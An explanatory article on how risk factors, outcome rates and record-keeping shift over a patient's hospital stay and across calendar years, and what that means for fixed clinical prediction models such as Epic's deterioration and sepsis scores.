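# Temporal distribution shift within a clinical dataset, and why one fixed model can underperform over a patient episode

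## What is temporal shift inside one clinical dataset?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses information about a patient (the predictors, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs) to estimate the probability of an event (the outcome, such as an infection, a move to intensive care, or death). Analysts usually build these models from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of each patient's measurements, orders, drugs and diagnoses, and usually assume that all its rows are draws from a single distribution. Temporal shift violates this assumption because the distribution changes over time, even though every row comes from the same hospital and database.

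Hundreds of hospitals run the Epic Deterioration Index, which the records vendor Epic Systems developed to warn staff that a patient may be about to get worse. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the index as a form of logistic regression on 31 clinical measures, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes as a number from 0 to 100. On four general wards at Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 alerted the patient's nurse and physician. The threshold was the same on every day of the stay. Half the patients on those wards stayed longer than four days, and the median stay was about nine days among those whose score ever reached 65. Epic has not published the model's structure, parameters or training procedure, as *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*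 notes, so outsiders cannot check how it treats a long stay.

Suppose a hospital builds its own score of this type and fits one set of weights to every day of every stay in ten years of records. It scores a woman with pneumonia on her first day and again on her twelfth, when she has a central line and has had a week of antibiotics. Using the same formula both times is sound only if a given heart rate, white cell count and drug list carry the same risk on both days, and the same risk in the tenth year of records as in the first.

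### Two clocks

Each row of a hospital dataset can be dated in two ways. Stay time is measured from the start of the patient's episode, a continuous period of care such as a hospital stay, an intensive care stay, or the time a catheter is in place. Calendar time is the date of admission or enrolment. The woman's twelve days are a long span of stay time but a very short span of calendar time.

In *Relaxed Parameter Sharing*, Wang and colleagues (2019) distinguish a local, or relative, time scale from a global, or absolute, one. They study changes within an admission, which they describe as "often overlooked when modeling patient risk", rather than differences between, say, 2018 and 2019. Most writing on "drift" concerns changes over calendar time rather than changes within an admission. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025)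 study change between admission years. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) simulates 15 successive periods of data collection, in which the weights of the predictors change gradually and then jump, as they might when a hospital switches to a new system of diagnosis codes. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, "temporal dataset shift" means a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data to which a hospital later applies it.

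Clinical researchers have older terms that distinguish calendar time from follow-up time. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) lists both "historical" transportability, meaning a model remains valid in patients from another calendar period, and "follow-up" transportability, meaning it remains valid over a different length of follow-up.

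An analyst can learn a stay-time shift from existing data because ten years of records already contain thousands of twelfth days, and next year's patients will have twelfth days too. A calendar-time shift requires a guess about the future, since next year's records don't exist yet. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explicitly makes the usual assumption that the newest part of the dataset resembles the population in which the model will run.

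The effect of one risk factor can change along both clocks at once. In *Understanding the dynamic impact of COVID-19 through competing risk modeling*, Wu, Kalbfleisch and colleagues (2022) studied readmission and death after 436,745 hospital discharges of American dialysis patients during the first ten months of 2020. An ordinary model would give a COVID-19 diagnosis one constant weight, β, which assumes that its effect stays the same along both clocks. They wrote the weight as β(t, x), where t is the number of days since discharge and x is the number of days since the pandemic began.

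Researchers also choose when to start counting a patient's time. Wu and colleagues start at discharge for readmissions. *Improving early prediction for adverse dengue outcomes* counts days of illness, so a patient who comes to hospital on the fourth day of a fever is on day four of the illness but day one of the hospital stay.

### Covariate, outcome-rate and conditional shift

Let X stand for the predictors as the record holds them, Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and t for time on either clock. The object of interest is the joint distribution of predictors and outcome at a given time, which splits into two factors:

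P(X, Y | t) = P(X | t) × P(Y | X, t)

Temporal shift occurs whenever this joint distribution differs between two values of t. Elayan and colleagues use the same notation with only two times, before and after a change. A model fitted to all rows alike is in effect fitted to an average of the distributions at the different times, weighted by the number of rows at each time.

Covariate shift, which statisticians also call case-mix shift, is a change in the distribution of the predictors, P(X). For example, few patients are on a ventilator in the first hour of an intensive care stay, and many are by the second day. The strict definition also requires that the risk for any given predictor values stays the same.

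Outcome-rate shift is a change in P(Y), such as when hospital-acquired infections are more frequent per patient-day in the second week than in the first. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists prior probability shift, label shift and prevalence shift as other names for it.

Conditional shift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same predictor values now carry a different risk. A previous hospital admission might be a strong predictor of a patient's infection risk on day one and a much weaker one on day twelve. The same survey of medical imaging gives an example over calendar time, in which a patchy "ground-glass" pattern on a chest X-ray could be labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might indicate COVID-19 afterwards.

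These definitions overlap, and a rise in the outcome rate can leave a model correct or make it wrong. Suppose antibiotics raise the risk of some infection from 1% to 3% on every day of the stay. If 20% of patients are on antibiotics early and 80% later, the overall rate climbs from 1.4% to 2.6%, but a model that predicts 3% for patients on antibiotics and 1% for the rest is correct throughout. Now suppose a disease causes a symptom that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given the symptom are three times the overall odds of disease. A patient with the symptom therefore has a 25% chance of the disease when prevalence is 10%, and a 56% chance when prevalence is 30%. The symptom is as common as before in people with the disease and in people without it, but the correct risk for the same patient has more than doubled,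 so a model with the old prevalence built into it is now wrong. A rising outcome rate does not by itself show that P(Y | X) has changed, so the analyst has to look at the risk within groups of similar patients.

Covariate shift would be harmless with unlimited data and a correctly specified model. But Elayan and colleagues point out that with a finite sample, the model fits best where the development data are densest, which may not be where future patients fall.

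The literature uses the terms for these shifts loosely. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares heart rates and respiratory rates between two calendar eras as evidence of "concept drift", but it looks only at the predictors, and a change in their distribution is covariate shift. X also contains only what staff measured and recorded. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a separate term, clinical presence shift, for changes in when clinicians see patients and which measurements they take. These changes can alter both the recorded P(X) and the apparent P(Y | X) even when the patients stay the same.

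### New inputs and new parameters

A static prediction is made once, from the information available at the start of an episode: risk = f(x₀; θ), where x₀ contains the first day's predictor values and θ contains the model's parameters, the numbers set by fitting. Repeated prediction with a fixed model uses each day's values but keeps the same parameters: risk on day t = f(xₜ; θ). A model with time-varying parameters lets them change from day to day as well: risk on day t = f(xₜ; θₜ).

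It is easy to mistake repeated prediction for a model that adapts. An invented infection score with two yes-or-no inputs shows the difference:

log-odds of infection = −4 + 0.7 × (antibiotic this stay) + 1.0 × (previous admission this year)

On day one, a patient has a previous admission and no antibiotic, so the sum is −3.0 and the predicted risk is 4.7%. By day twelve she has had an antibiotic, which raises the sum to −2.3 and the predicted risk to 9.1%. But suppose the correct weight for a previous admission is only 0.3 by day twelve. Then the sum should still be −3.0 and the risk 4.7%. Fresh data about the patient won't correct the 9.1%, because her inputs are already accurate and the error is in the weight.

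Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2016), in *Patient Risk Stratification with Time-Varying Parameters*, criticized earlier risk models for *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that can take over the gut after antibiotics, because the patient and the risk estimate changed over time but the model stayed fixed. They suggested that a patient's history might matter less as the stay goes on, which is a hypothesis about θ that has to be tested on data. Fixed models are also common outside hospitals. Parast, Mathews and Friedberg (2019), in *Dynamic risk prediction for diabetes using biomarker change measurements*, give the example of the Framingham Risk Score, a formula for the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease. If a patient comes in at 40 and again at 60, the formula applies the same coefficients to different blood pressure and cholesterol values.

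Studies use the words "static" and "dynamic" inconsistently. Parast and colleagues call a model static if its coefficients never change, even when a clinic enters new measurements every year. Paukner, Ladner and Zhao (2024), in *Dynamic risk prediction of survival in liver cirrhosis*, apply the word to a baseline model with baseline values, the same model with current values, and even a new model at each time point, because none of these takes account of the patient's history. It is safer to check, for each study, whether the model's inputs change, whether its parameters change, and whether its inputs include past values.

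Paukner and colleagues use landmarks, which are chosen moments in the episode when the analyst predicts risk anew for the patients still at risk. Patients who have already had the outcome drop out, as do those who have had a competing event, such as discharge or death, after which the outcome can no longer occur. The risk being estimated therefore changes along with the patients. At a landmark, the model estimates risk for someone who has reached that point without either event, rather than for everyone on arrival.

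The analyst can fit a separate model at each landmark, or stack the data from all landmarks and fit one landmark supermodel with landmark time as an input. The supermodel's weights can vary with landmark time ℓ, for instance β(ℓ) = β₀ + β₁ℓ + β₂ℓ², so a single fit can give a blood test a different weight at each landmark. The dengue study does something similar by letting every predictor interact with the day of illness. Adding the day only as an extra input is a weaker step, because it shifts every patient's log-odds on a given day by the same amount and keeps the relative weights of the other predictors the same on every day.

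### Models, measures and data

The invented example uses logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. A recurrent neural network reads a record one time step at a time and carries forward an internal state that summarises the earlier steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common type, with gates that regulate what the state keeps. As Oh and colleagues stress, a standard LSTM applies the same parameters at every step, so it is still a fixed model in the sense above, even though it has a memory.

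Analysts fit a model on a training set and check it on a test set of records not used in the fitting. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this check internal validation if the test patients come from the same population as the training patients, and external validation if they come from another place, period or setting.

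The most common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of a model's risks by 100 would not change it.

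The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) and recall (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags). As *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) explains, a model with no predictive ability has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of the outcome. An AUPRC of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance for an outcome that affects 20% of patients, but may be good for one that affects 1%. The AUPRC can also change from one day of the stay to another just because the outcome rate changes.

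Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Regressing the outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds gives the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme at both ends. The calibration intercept shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average.

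A bootstrap confidence interval estimates how much any of these numbers depends on which patients happened to be in the test sample. The analyst redraws the test patients at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, recomputes the measure each time and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Much of the research uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public set of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data, distributes it to researchers who sign a data use agreement. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents a version of its successor that covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 intensive care stays.

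MIMIC-IV can show changes during a patient's stay to the hour, but changes from one calendar year to the next only roughly. To protect privacy, its curators move all of a patient's dates into the future by one random offset. Two measurements taken four hours apart remain four hours apart, but two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have come years apart. The only guide to the true date is a three-year band, such as 2011 to 2013. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use a published procedure to assign each admission to a single year, and accept that the assignment may be off by a year in either direction.

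## How do risk factors and outcomes change during a hospital stay?

The largest studies of how risk factors and outcomes change during a stay use intensive care registries, databases to which a country's units report each patient's diagnosis, first-day measurements and outcome. Some patients survive the illness that brought them into intensive care but can't leave because their organs keep failing. Clinicians call this persistent critical illness. If it is a distinct state, the admission diagnosis should predict a patient's outcome less well as the stay goes on, which researchers can test with registry data.

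In *Timing of onset and burden of persistent critical illness* (2016), Iwashyna, Hodgson and colleagues compared how well two groups of patient characteristics, both known on arrival in the intensive care unit, predict death in hospital as the stay continues. Acute characteristics are the admission diagnosis and disturbances in physiology, such as low blood pressure. Antecedent characteristics, such as age, sex and chronic disease, predate the illness. They built one risk score from each group and compared the AUROCs of the two scores day by day, each time only among patients still in the unit. They defined the onset of persistent critical illness as the crossover, the day on which the acute score stops being the better predictor.

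A study of 1,028,235 patients in 182 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand from 2000 to 2014 used half of the data to build an acute score and an antecedent score, and the other half to check them. On admission, the acute score had an AUROC of 0.898. After ten days in the unit, it predicted death no better than the antecedent score. The same group had earlier asked intensive care clinicians in the two countries when persistent critical illness begins, and the median answer was also ten days.

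### The crossover in other countries

Several groups have since repeated the comparison. *The performance of acute versus antecedent patient characteristics for 1-year mortality prediction* (Kerckhoffs, Brinkman and colleagues, 2020) used the Dutch national registry and examined deaths within a year as well as in hospital. *Timing of Onset, Burden, and Postdischarge Mortality of Persistent Critical Illness* (Shaw, Viglianti and colleagues, 2020) covered Scottish patients who needed the highest level of intensive care. *Timing and burden of persistent critical illness in UK intensive care units* (Harrison, Creagh-Brown and Rowan, 2023) covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland. *Timing of onset of persistent critical illness in Japan* (Ohbe, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which Iwashyna co-authored, closely followed the Australian method.

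| Study | Patients | Crossover day, death in hospital | Share of patients who stayed that long | Their share of intensive care bed-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwashyna and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand | 1,028,235 | 10 | 5.0% | 32.8% |
| Harrison and colleagues, UK without Scotland | 835,946 | 11 | 9% | 45% |
| Kerckhoffs and colleagues, Netherlands | 400,248 | 7 | 7.8% | 52.4% |
| Shaw and colleagues, Scotland | 72,253 | 5 | 33.8% | 72.3% |
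| Ohbe and colleagues, Japan | 285,567 | none by day 28 | | |

In reviewing earlier work, Ohbe and colleagues describe two more cohorts. Among 17,783 patients in 12 units in Alberta, Canada, the crossover came on day 9, with a range of day 5 to day 21 across subgroups. In the US veterans' hospitals, it came between days 16 and 24.

In the Netherlands, the antecedent model's AUROC for death in hospital fell from 0.71 on admission to 0.66 among patients who stayed at least seven days. It overtook the acute model because the acute model's AUROC fell further over the same period, from 0.88 to 0.64. From day 10, adding the acute characteristics to the antecedent ones no longer improved the prediction. For death within a year, the antecedent model overtook the acute model after only three days, which Kerckhoffs and colleagues attribute to age and chronic disease mattering more than the acute illness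 once a patient has left hospital.

Japan is an exception to this pattern. The antecedent model's AUROC levelled off at about 0.67, as it did elsewhere, but the acute model stayed ahead, at 0.758 against 0.669 on day 10 and 0.700 against 0.667 on day 28. Overfitting may explain part of the late lead, because the acute model had 122 diagnoses among its inputs, only 2,551 patients remained on day 28, and the reported AUROCs appear to come from the whole cohort, without the separate validation half that the Australian study used. It can't explain the gap on day 10, when more than 20,000 patients remained. Ohbe and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative explanation, that Japanese units seldom withdraw life support, so patients with a poor outlook on admission stay longer before they die.

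The crossover day also depends on calendar time. In Scotland, it moved later by an average of 0.36 days a year between 2005 and 2014. In Japan, it fell on day 24 for patients admitted before the COVID-19 pandemic but had not occurred by day 28 for those admitted later.

The crossover also varies by diagnosis, but those figures need more caution. It ranged from day 7 to day 22 across diagnostic groups in the Australian and New Zealand data. In Japan it ranged from day 13 for respiratory patients to day 24 after cardiac surgery, although the Japanese cohort as a whole had no crossover. Ohbe and colleagues point out that splitting patients by diagnosis removes one of the acute model's main predictors, so an earlier crossover within a group is partly a product of the split. A population average also doesn't identify which patients have persistent critical illness. In *The impact of mechanical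 ventilation on long-term survival* (2025), only 84 of 609 patients met all four of the definitions compared.

### What first-day measurements cannot show

These results don't measure how much a fixed model loses over a stay, because the Japanese and UK groups fitted new models for each day, using only the patients still in the unit. The Japanese acute model's performance still fell from 0.920 to 0.700 because its inputs were always the first-day measurements. On day 10, it was still using the blood pressure and coma score from day 1.

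Write x₀ for a patient's measurements on arrival and xₜ for the same patient's measurements on day t. The registry studies estimate the risk of death given x₀ among patients still in the unit on day t. Summing over every condition xₜ that such a patient could be in by then, this risk splits into two parts:

P(Y | x₀, in unit on day t) = Σ P(Y | xₜ, x₀, in unit on day t) × P(xₜ | x₀, in unit on day t)

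The second factor describes the condition on day t of patients who arrived in condition x₀. It changes as patients recover, get worse, leave or die. The risk on the left can therefore change from day to day even if a given set of current measurements always carries the same risk. A model using today's values would need different weights on different days only if the first factor changed.

The crossover therefore combines out-of-date measurements, a change in which patients remain in the unit, and a true conditional shift. It is good evidence that an admission score shouldn't guide decisions in the second week, but it can't establish that a model given fresh data each morning would need new parameters.

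### Who is still in the unit

Patients who remain in intensive care are a selected group, because many others recover and move to a ward, usually soon, and some of the sickest die. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, a cohort of 32,618 patients shrank to 20,381 in the second 24 hours and 13,670 in the third, while the share of remaining patients who later died in hospital rose from 11.0% to 13.6% and then 16.2%.

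Patient mix and mortality change greatly over a longer stay. In Japan, patients admitted after planned surgery made up 58.5% of the cohort on day 1 and 14.0% of those still in the unit on day 10. Hospital mortality was 8.2% in the whole cohort, 28.5% among patients still there on day 10 and 46.7% among those there on day 28. Dutch mortality also rose at first, from 11.5% overall to 26.8% for stays of at least seven days, but then levelled off and was 24.0% for stays of 28 days or more. Outcome rates are well documented to change over a stay, but the pattern depends on the country. Adding the day of stay as a model input would help throughout a Japanese stay, but mainly during the first week in the Netherlands.

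Selection alone can lower an AUROC, even when every predicted risk is exactly right. In this invented example, a score puts patients into three groups, and the risk within each group is the same on day 7 as on day 1:

| Group | Risk of death | Patients on day 1 | Patients still there on day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 800 | 50 |
| Middle | 30% | 100 | 50 |
| High | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Overall death rate | | 13.6% | 22.7% |
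| AUROC | | 0.92 | 0.84 |

By day 7, most of the patients who were easy to classify have gone, and the middle group makes up nearly half of the remaining patients. The AUROC drops by 0.08 and the death rate rises by two thirds, even though P(Y | X) does not change.

Patients' risk changes after their first day in hospital. Ohbe and colleagues grouped patients by the risk that a model had predicted for them on admission. Among those with a predicted risk below 33%, hospital mortality was 3.9% on day 1 but 39.8% for those still in the unit on day 28. Patients who arrive with a good outlook and are still in intensive care four weeks later have usually had something go badly wrong. Among patients with a predicted risk above 66%, mortality fell from 81.9% to 62.6% by day 7 and then rose to 71.1%. After adjustment for antecedent characteristics, the high-risk patients had 72 times the odds of death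 of the low-risk patients on arrival, 4.9 times by day 10 and 2.4 times by day 28.

The characteristics of long-stay patients also vary with the setting, so it is hard to predict in which direction selection will shift a dataset. In *Critical Episodes of Inflammation, Catabolism, and Immunosuppression Define Mortality Risk* (2026), 820 of 3,374 patients became chronically critically ill. They were older than the others (a median of 68 against 60 years) and more often had heart failure and kidney disease. *Prevalence, characteristics and longer-term outcomes of patients with persistent critical illness* (Blayney, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) covered Scottish patients with COVID-19, almost half of whom developed persistent critical illness. In that group, patients with fewer chronic diseases were more likely to have a long stay. One possible reason is that patients with many chronic diseases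 died before their stay became long, or never reached intensive care.

### Scores that use each day's measurements

Kerckhoffs and colleagues proposed combining patient characteristics from before the stay with information collected during it, such as the development of organ failure. Several groups have built such models, which can partly separate the effects of old inputs from those of changing weights.

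Hug and Szolovits, in *ICU Acuity* (2009), used data from 10,066 patients in MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, to predict death in intensive care or within 30 days of leaving it. They fitted one logistic regression to the daily summaries from all days, and a separate regression for each of the first five days. Both approaches used that day's data, so they differed mainly in whether the weights could change from day to day. The single model's 35 inputs included the day of stay, so its baseline risk could also change.

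On held-out patients, the single model had an AUROC of 0.876 on day 1, 0.887 on day 3 and 0.863 on day 5, compared with 0.879, 0.876 and 0.858 for the day-specific models. Fitting separate weights for each day brought no visible benefit, and the single model was slightly ahead from day 2 onwards. Its AUROC also barely declined over the five days, while that of the Japanese acute model, which used first-day data, fell from 0.920 to 0.809. The two declines aren't strictly comparable, because Hug and Szolovits studied a different hospital and outcome and used far more inputs. But they also recalculated a version of SAPS II, an older severity score with few inputs, from each day's measurements. Its AUROC was 0.809 on day 1 and 0.805 on day 5, so stable performance doesn't seem to depend on having many variables. Out-of-date measurements probably explain much of the early fall in the registries.

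This comparison tests conditional shift imperfectly because the day-5 model was trained on 1,690 patient-days and the single model on 20,130, so any gain from better-fitting weights had to outweigh the noise from a much smaller sample. The data also stopped after the first week, before the crossover in most countries. Hug and Szolovits excluded patients with chronic kidney failure, those on the neurological and trauma services, and periods when a patient was no longer receiving full treatment.

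Hug and Szolovits also followed 538 patients who stayed at least five days and had a prediction from every model on every day. All the models classified these patients better over time, from the first day to the fifth. Hug and Szolovits suggest that selecting long-stay patients leaves a difficult middle group, between those who recover quickly and those who die quickly.

A single model can also learn from moments throughout the stay. In *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017), Johnson and Mark picked one random moment in each of 50,488 stays from MIMIC-III. They predicted death in hospital from vital signs in the preceding four hours and laboratory results from somewhat further back. Their best model used gradient boosting, which fits many small decision trees one after another, and reached an AUROC of 0.920. The same method reached 0.927 when applied to every patient's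 first 24 hours, so the model that works at any hour did only slightly worse. However, each patient contributed one moment and most intensive care stays are short, so moments from the second or third week must have been rare in both training and testing. The model could therefore perform poorly in those weeks with little effect on the overall AUROC.

Daily measurements mattered less in *Prediction of in-hospital mortality among intensive care unit patients* (2023), which tested the Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score, version 2 (LAPS2), a single number that combines laboratory results and vital signs. The study used data from 13,993 patients in five hospitals and held out each hospital in turn for testing. Models that used both the admission score and a score recalculated every day had AUROCs from 0.772 to 0.878, compared with 0.768 to 0.867 for models that used the admission score alone.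 The daily scores also improved calibration among patients with a predicted risk below 50%.

A gain of about 0.01 at most is far smaller than we would expect if out-of-date measurements fully explained the fall in the registries. The gain may be small partly because these figures pool early and late days. An admission score does well early, when it is still recent, and the early days include every patient. LAPS2 also reduces the patient's condition to a single number, which may discard some day-to-day changes.

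### Do the weights change too?

The most direct evidence in intensive care comes from Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Associations Between Selected Clinical Indicators and In-Hospital Mortality*. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education website, they divided 19,439 intensive care encounters into successive intervals between laboratory results, averaging about eight and a half hours. In each interval, they estimated how strongly each indicator was associated with death in hospital. A third of all hospital deaths occurred within the first 20 intervals, or roughly a week.

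The odds ratios for age and sex were stable across the time segments, and those for platelet count and haemoglobin varied little. Those for bilirubin and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) varied widely. For life-support treatments such as mechanical ventilation and dialysis, odds ratios ranged from 1.43 to 4.75. These correspond to logistic regression weights of 0.36 to 1.56, because the weight of a yes-or-no predictor is the logarithm of its odds ratio. The range covers more than one treatment, so the odds ratio for any single treatment may have varied less.

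This is much closer to a conditional shift than the crossover is, because the indicators come from the same intervals in which the association is estimated. It is still unclear how much accuracy a fixed model would lose. Some of the variation may be sampling error, and correlated predictors can often compensate for a wrong weight on one of them. Treatments are also unusual predictors because they reflect clinicians' decisions, and the reasons for putting a patient on a ventilator may differ between the first evening and the fifth day.

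A patient's frailty before admission can't change during the stay, so a score for it doesn't go out of date as first-day measurements do. In Australia and New Zealand, staff scored 269,785 patients on a scale from very fit to very severely frail. Adding this score to a model with acute and antecedent characteristics raised the AUROC by 0.1 percentage points on day 1 and by 3.6 points on day 17. Among patients still in the unit on day 7, 304 of the 905 frailest died in hospital, against 433 of the 3,786 fittest. On day 21 the figures were 36 of 92 and 88 of 624. The unadjusted odds ratio is 3.9 on both days, so between those days, at least, frailty could add more to the AUROC because the first-day measurements were losing their value, without any change in its own association with death.

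Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz suspected that patient history would matter less as a stay went on, whereas the registries seem to show it mattering more. Both can be true, because the registries combine history with measurements that are ten days old, while a daily infection model combines it with that morning's drugs and laboratory results. The infection models of Wiens and colleagues, and the neural networks of Oh and colleagues, estimate how the weights of such risk factors change when the inputs are current.

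## How much of the change comes from care and record-keeping?

Some of the change over a hospital stay may come from how staff observe and treat patients rather than from the illness. The treatments whose odds ratios varied in the study by Roth and colleagues reflect staff decisions, as does much of the rest of a hospital record. For example, a potassium result exists only because someone ordered the test.

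### Tests become less frequent

Staff usually test a patient most in the first day or so, while they are working out what is wrong, and less often once the patient is stable. Analysts commonly fill each gap with the last available result. That result may be two hours old on the first day and 30 hours old on the eighth, so the same input describes the patient less accurately as the stay goes on.

A missing test result is also informative, because staff don't choose whom to test at random. On a hypothetical ward, 10% of patients are deteriorating and have a 30% risk of death, and the other 90% have a 5% risk. On day one, staff measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) in everyone, so the average risk among patients with a result is the ward average, 7.5%. On day eight, the mix of patients and their risks are unchanged, but staff measure lactate in only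 80% of the deteriorating patients and 10% of the others. The average risk is now 17% for patients with a result, more than double the day-one figure, and 5.6% for those without one.

This is an example of clinical presence shift, which Jeanselme and colleagues define formally in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. X is all the measurements that staff could take, whether or not they took them, O is which tests they carried out, and E is the time since the previous set of tests. Under clinical presence shift, the distribution of O and E changes while P(X) and P(Y | X, O, E) stay the same.

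*Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) examined how well such signals predict death in more than 50,000 adults in MIMIC-III. For each of 12 blood tests, the study compared a logistic regression that used only the result with one that also used the number of measurements in the first 24 hours and the clock hour. The extra variables raised the AUROC for every test except albumin, haematocrit and potassium. Because each model used only one blood test, the gain is weak evidence of how much the counts would add to a model that uses the full record.

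More testing did not always mean a sicker patient. Mortality was lowest among patients with one to three measurements for most tests, but among those with six to ten for haematocrit, glucose and potassium. After adjustment for severity and other factors, patients with one to three blood oxygen measurements had about twice the odds of death of those with none, while patients with more than ten had 0.59 times the odds.

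The hour of a test was linked to opposite risks in different hospital settings. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest mortality among intensive care patients whose white cell count was measured in the early morning. Earlier research on 669,452 hospital patients had found the highest risk at that time of day, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the difference in setting. A patient who moves from intensive care to a ward changes setting within a single stay. If the difference is real, a model that gives the hour of a test a fixed weight would be wrong in at least one setting.

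### Treatment changes the values

Treatment also changes the measured values. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the distribution of patients' highest blood oxygen pressure on the first day had peaks at about 100 and 400 mm Hg. Nobody reaches 400 breathing ordinary air, so the upper peak must come from patients receiving extra oxygen, many of them probably on a ventilator. Zhang and colleagues considered the lowest value of the day a better guide to how short of oxygen a patient was.

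Suppose the woman with pneumonia arrives with an oxygen pressure of 55 and has a value of 95 on day three, when she is on a ventilator. A model without ventilation status as an input would lower its estimate of her risk, although her lungs may be no better. Most patients with a value of 95 on day one are breathing unaided, but by day three many more of them are on ventilators, so the risk associated with that value rises. This conditional shift in the recorded data shrinks or disappears if the model also has ventilation status.

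Adding treatments to the inputs creates a different problem, because a treatment can reveal what the clinician already suspects.

### Orders can reveal a diagnosis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the same company as the Deterioration Index, is meant to warn staff before it develops. Its first version was a logistic regression that had antibiotics among its predictors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each stay up to three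 different cut-off times:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a University of Michigan news release, compared the tool's accuracy before treatment with a coin toss. Jenna Wiens, who co-authored the study and helped develop the *C. difficile* models with time-varying weights, suspected that the data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. Epic's reply is compatible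 with the measured accuracy, since an alert could help patients in a hospital where staff respond to it differently.

Only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from clinician orders. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinician orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs. A rough reading is that 0.09 of the 0.15 drop would affect any model that had to predict earlier from a much thinner record, and that the remaining 0.06 reflects dependence on clinicians' actions. The median number of orders was 22 at the earlier cut-off and 79 when patients met the criteria. The split is only approximate because the two models differed in other ways, and nursing scores may also reflect some clinical suspicion.

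### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted decision trees that a hospital can retrain on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, a drop of at most 0.03. This is a large improvement on the first version, which reached only 0.65 to 0.84 before the criteria at the same sites, so the old result of 0.47 shouldn't be used to judge the current model. However, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

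The outcome depends on clinicians' actions, which complicates these comparisons. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. They inferred suspicion from a culture order together with antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspects of infection can't count as a case. A model trained on this outcome partly learns to predict when clinicians will order a culture.

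The same difficulty affects *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The study ran a locally trained copy of the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so the scores could not influence staff. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when the study counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. That stability is largely built into the definition, because the study dated the start of Sepsis-3 from the earliest culture or antibiotic. Lactate orders are a more demanding test because they play no part in that date. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUROC to 0.75.

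Performance fell by at most 0.02 when Wong and colleagues used the lactate order as the cut-off, and it isn't clear why the two studies differ so much. The rule for discarding scores may have changed which patients remained in the comparison. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which would make sense if sepsis was more common among the remaining patients.

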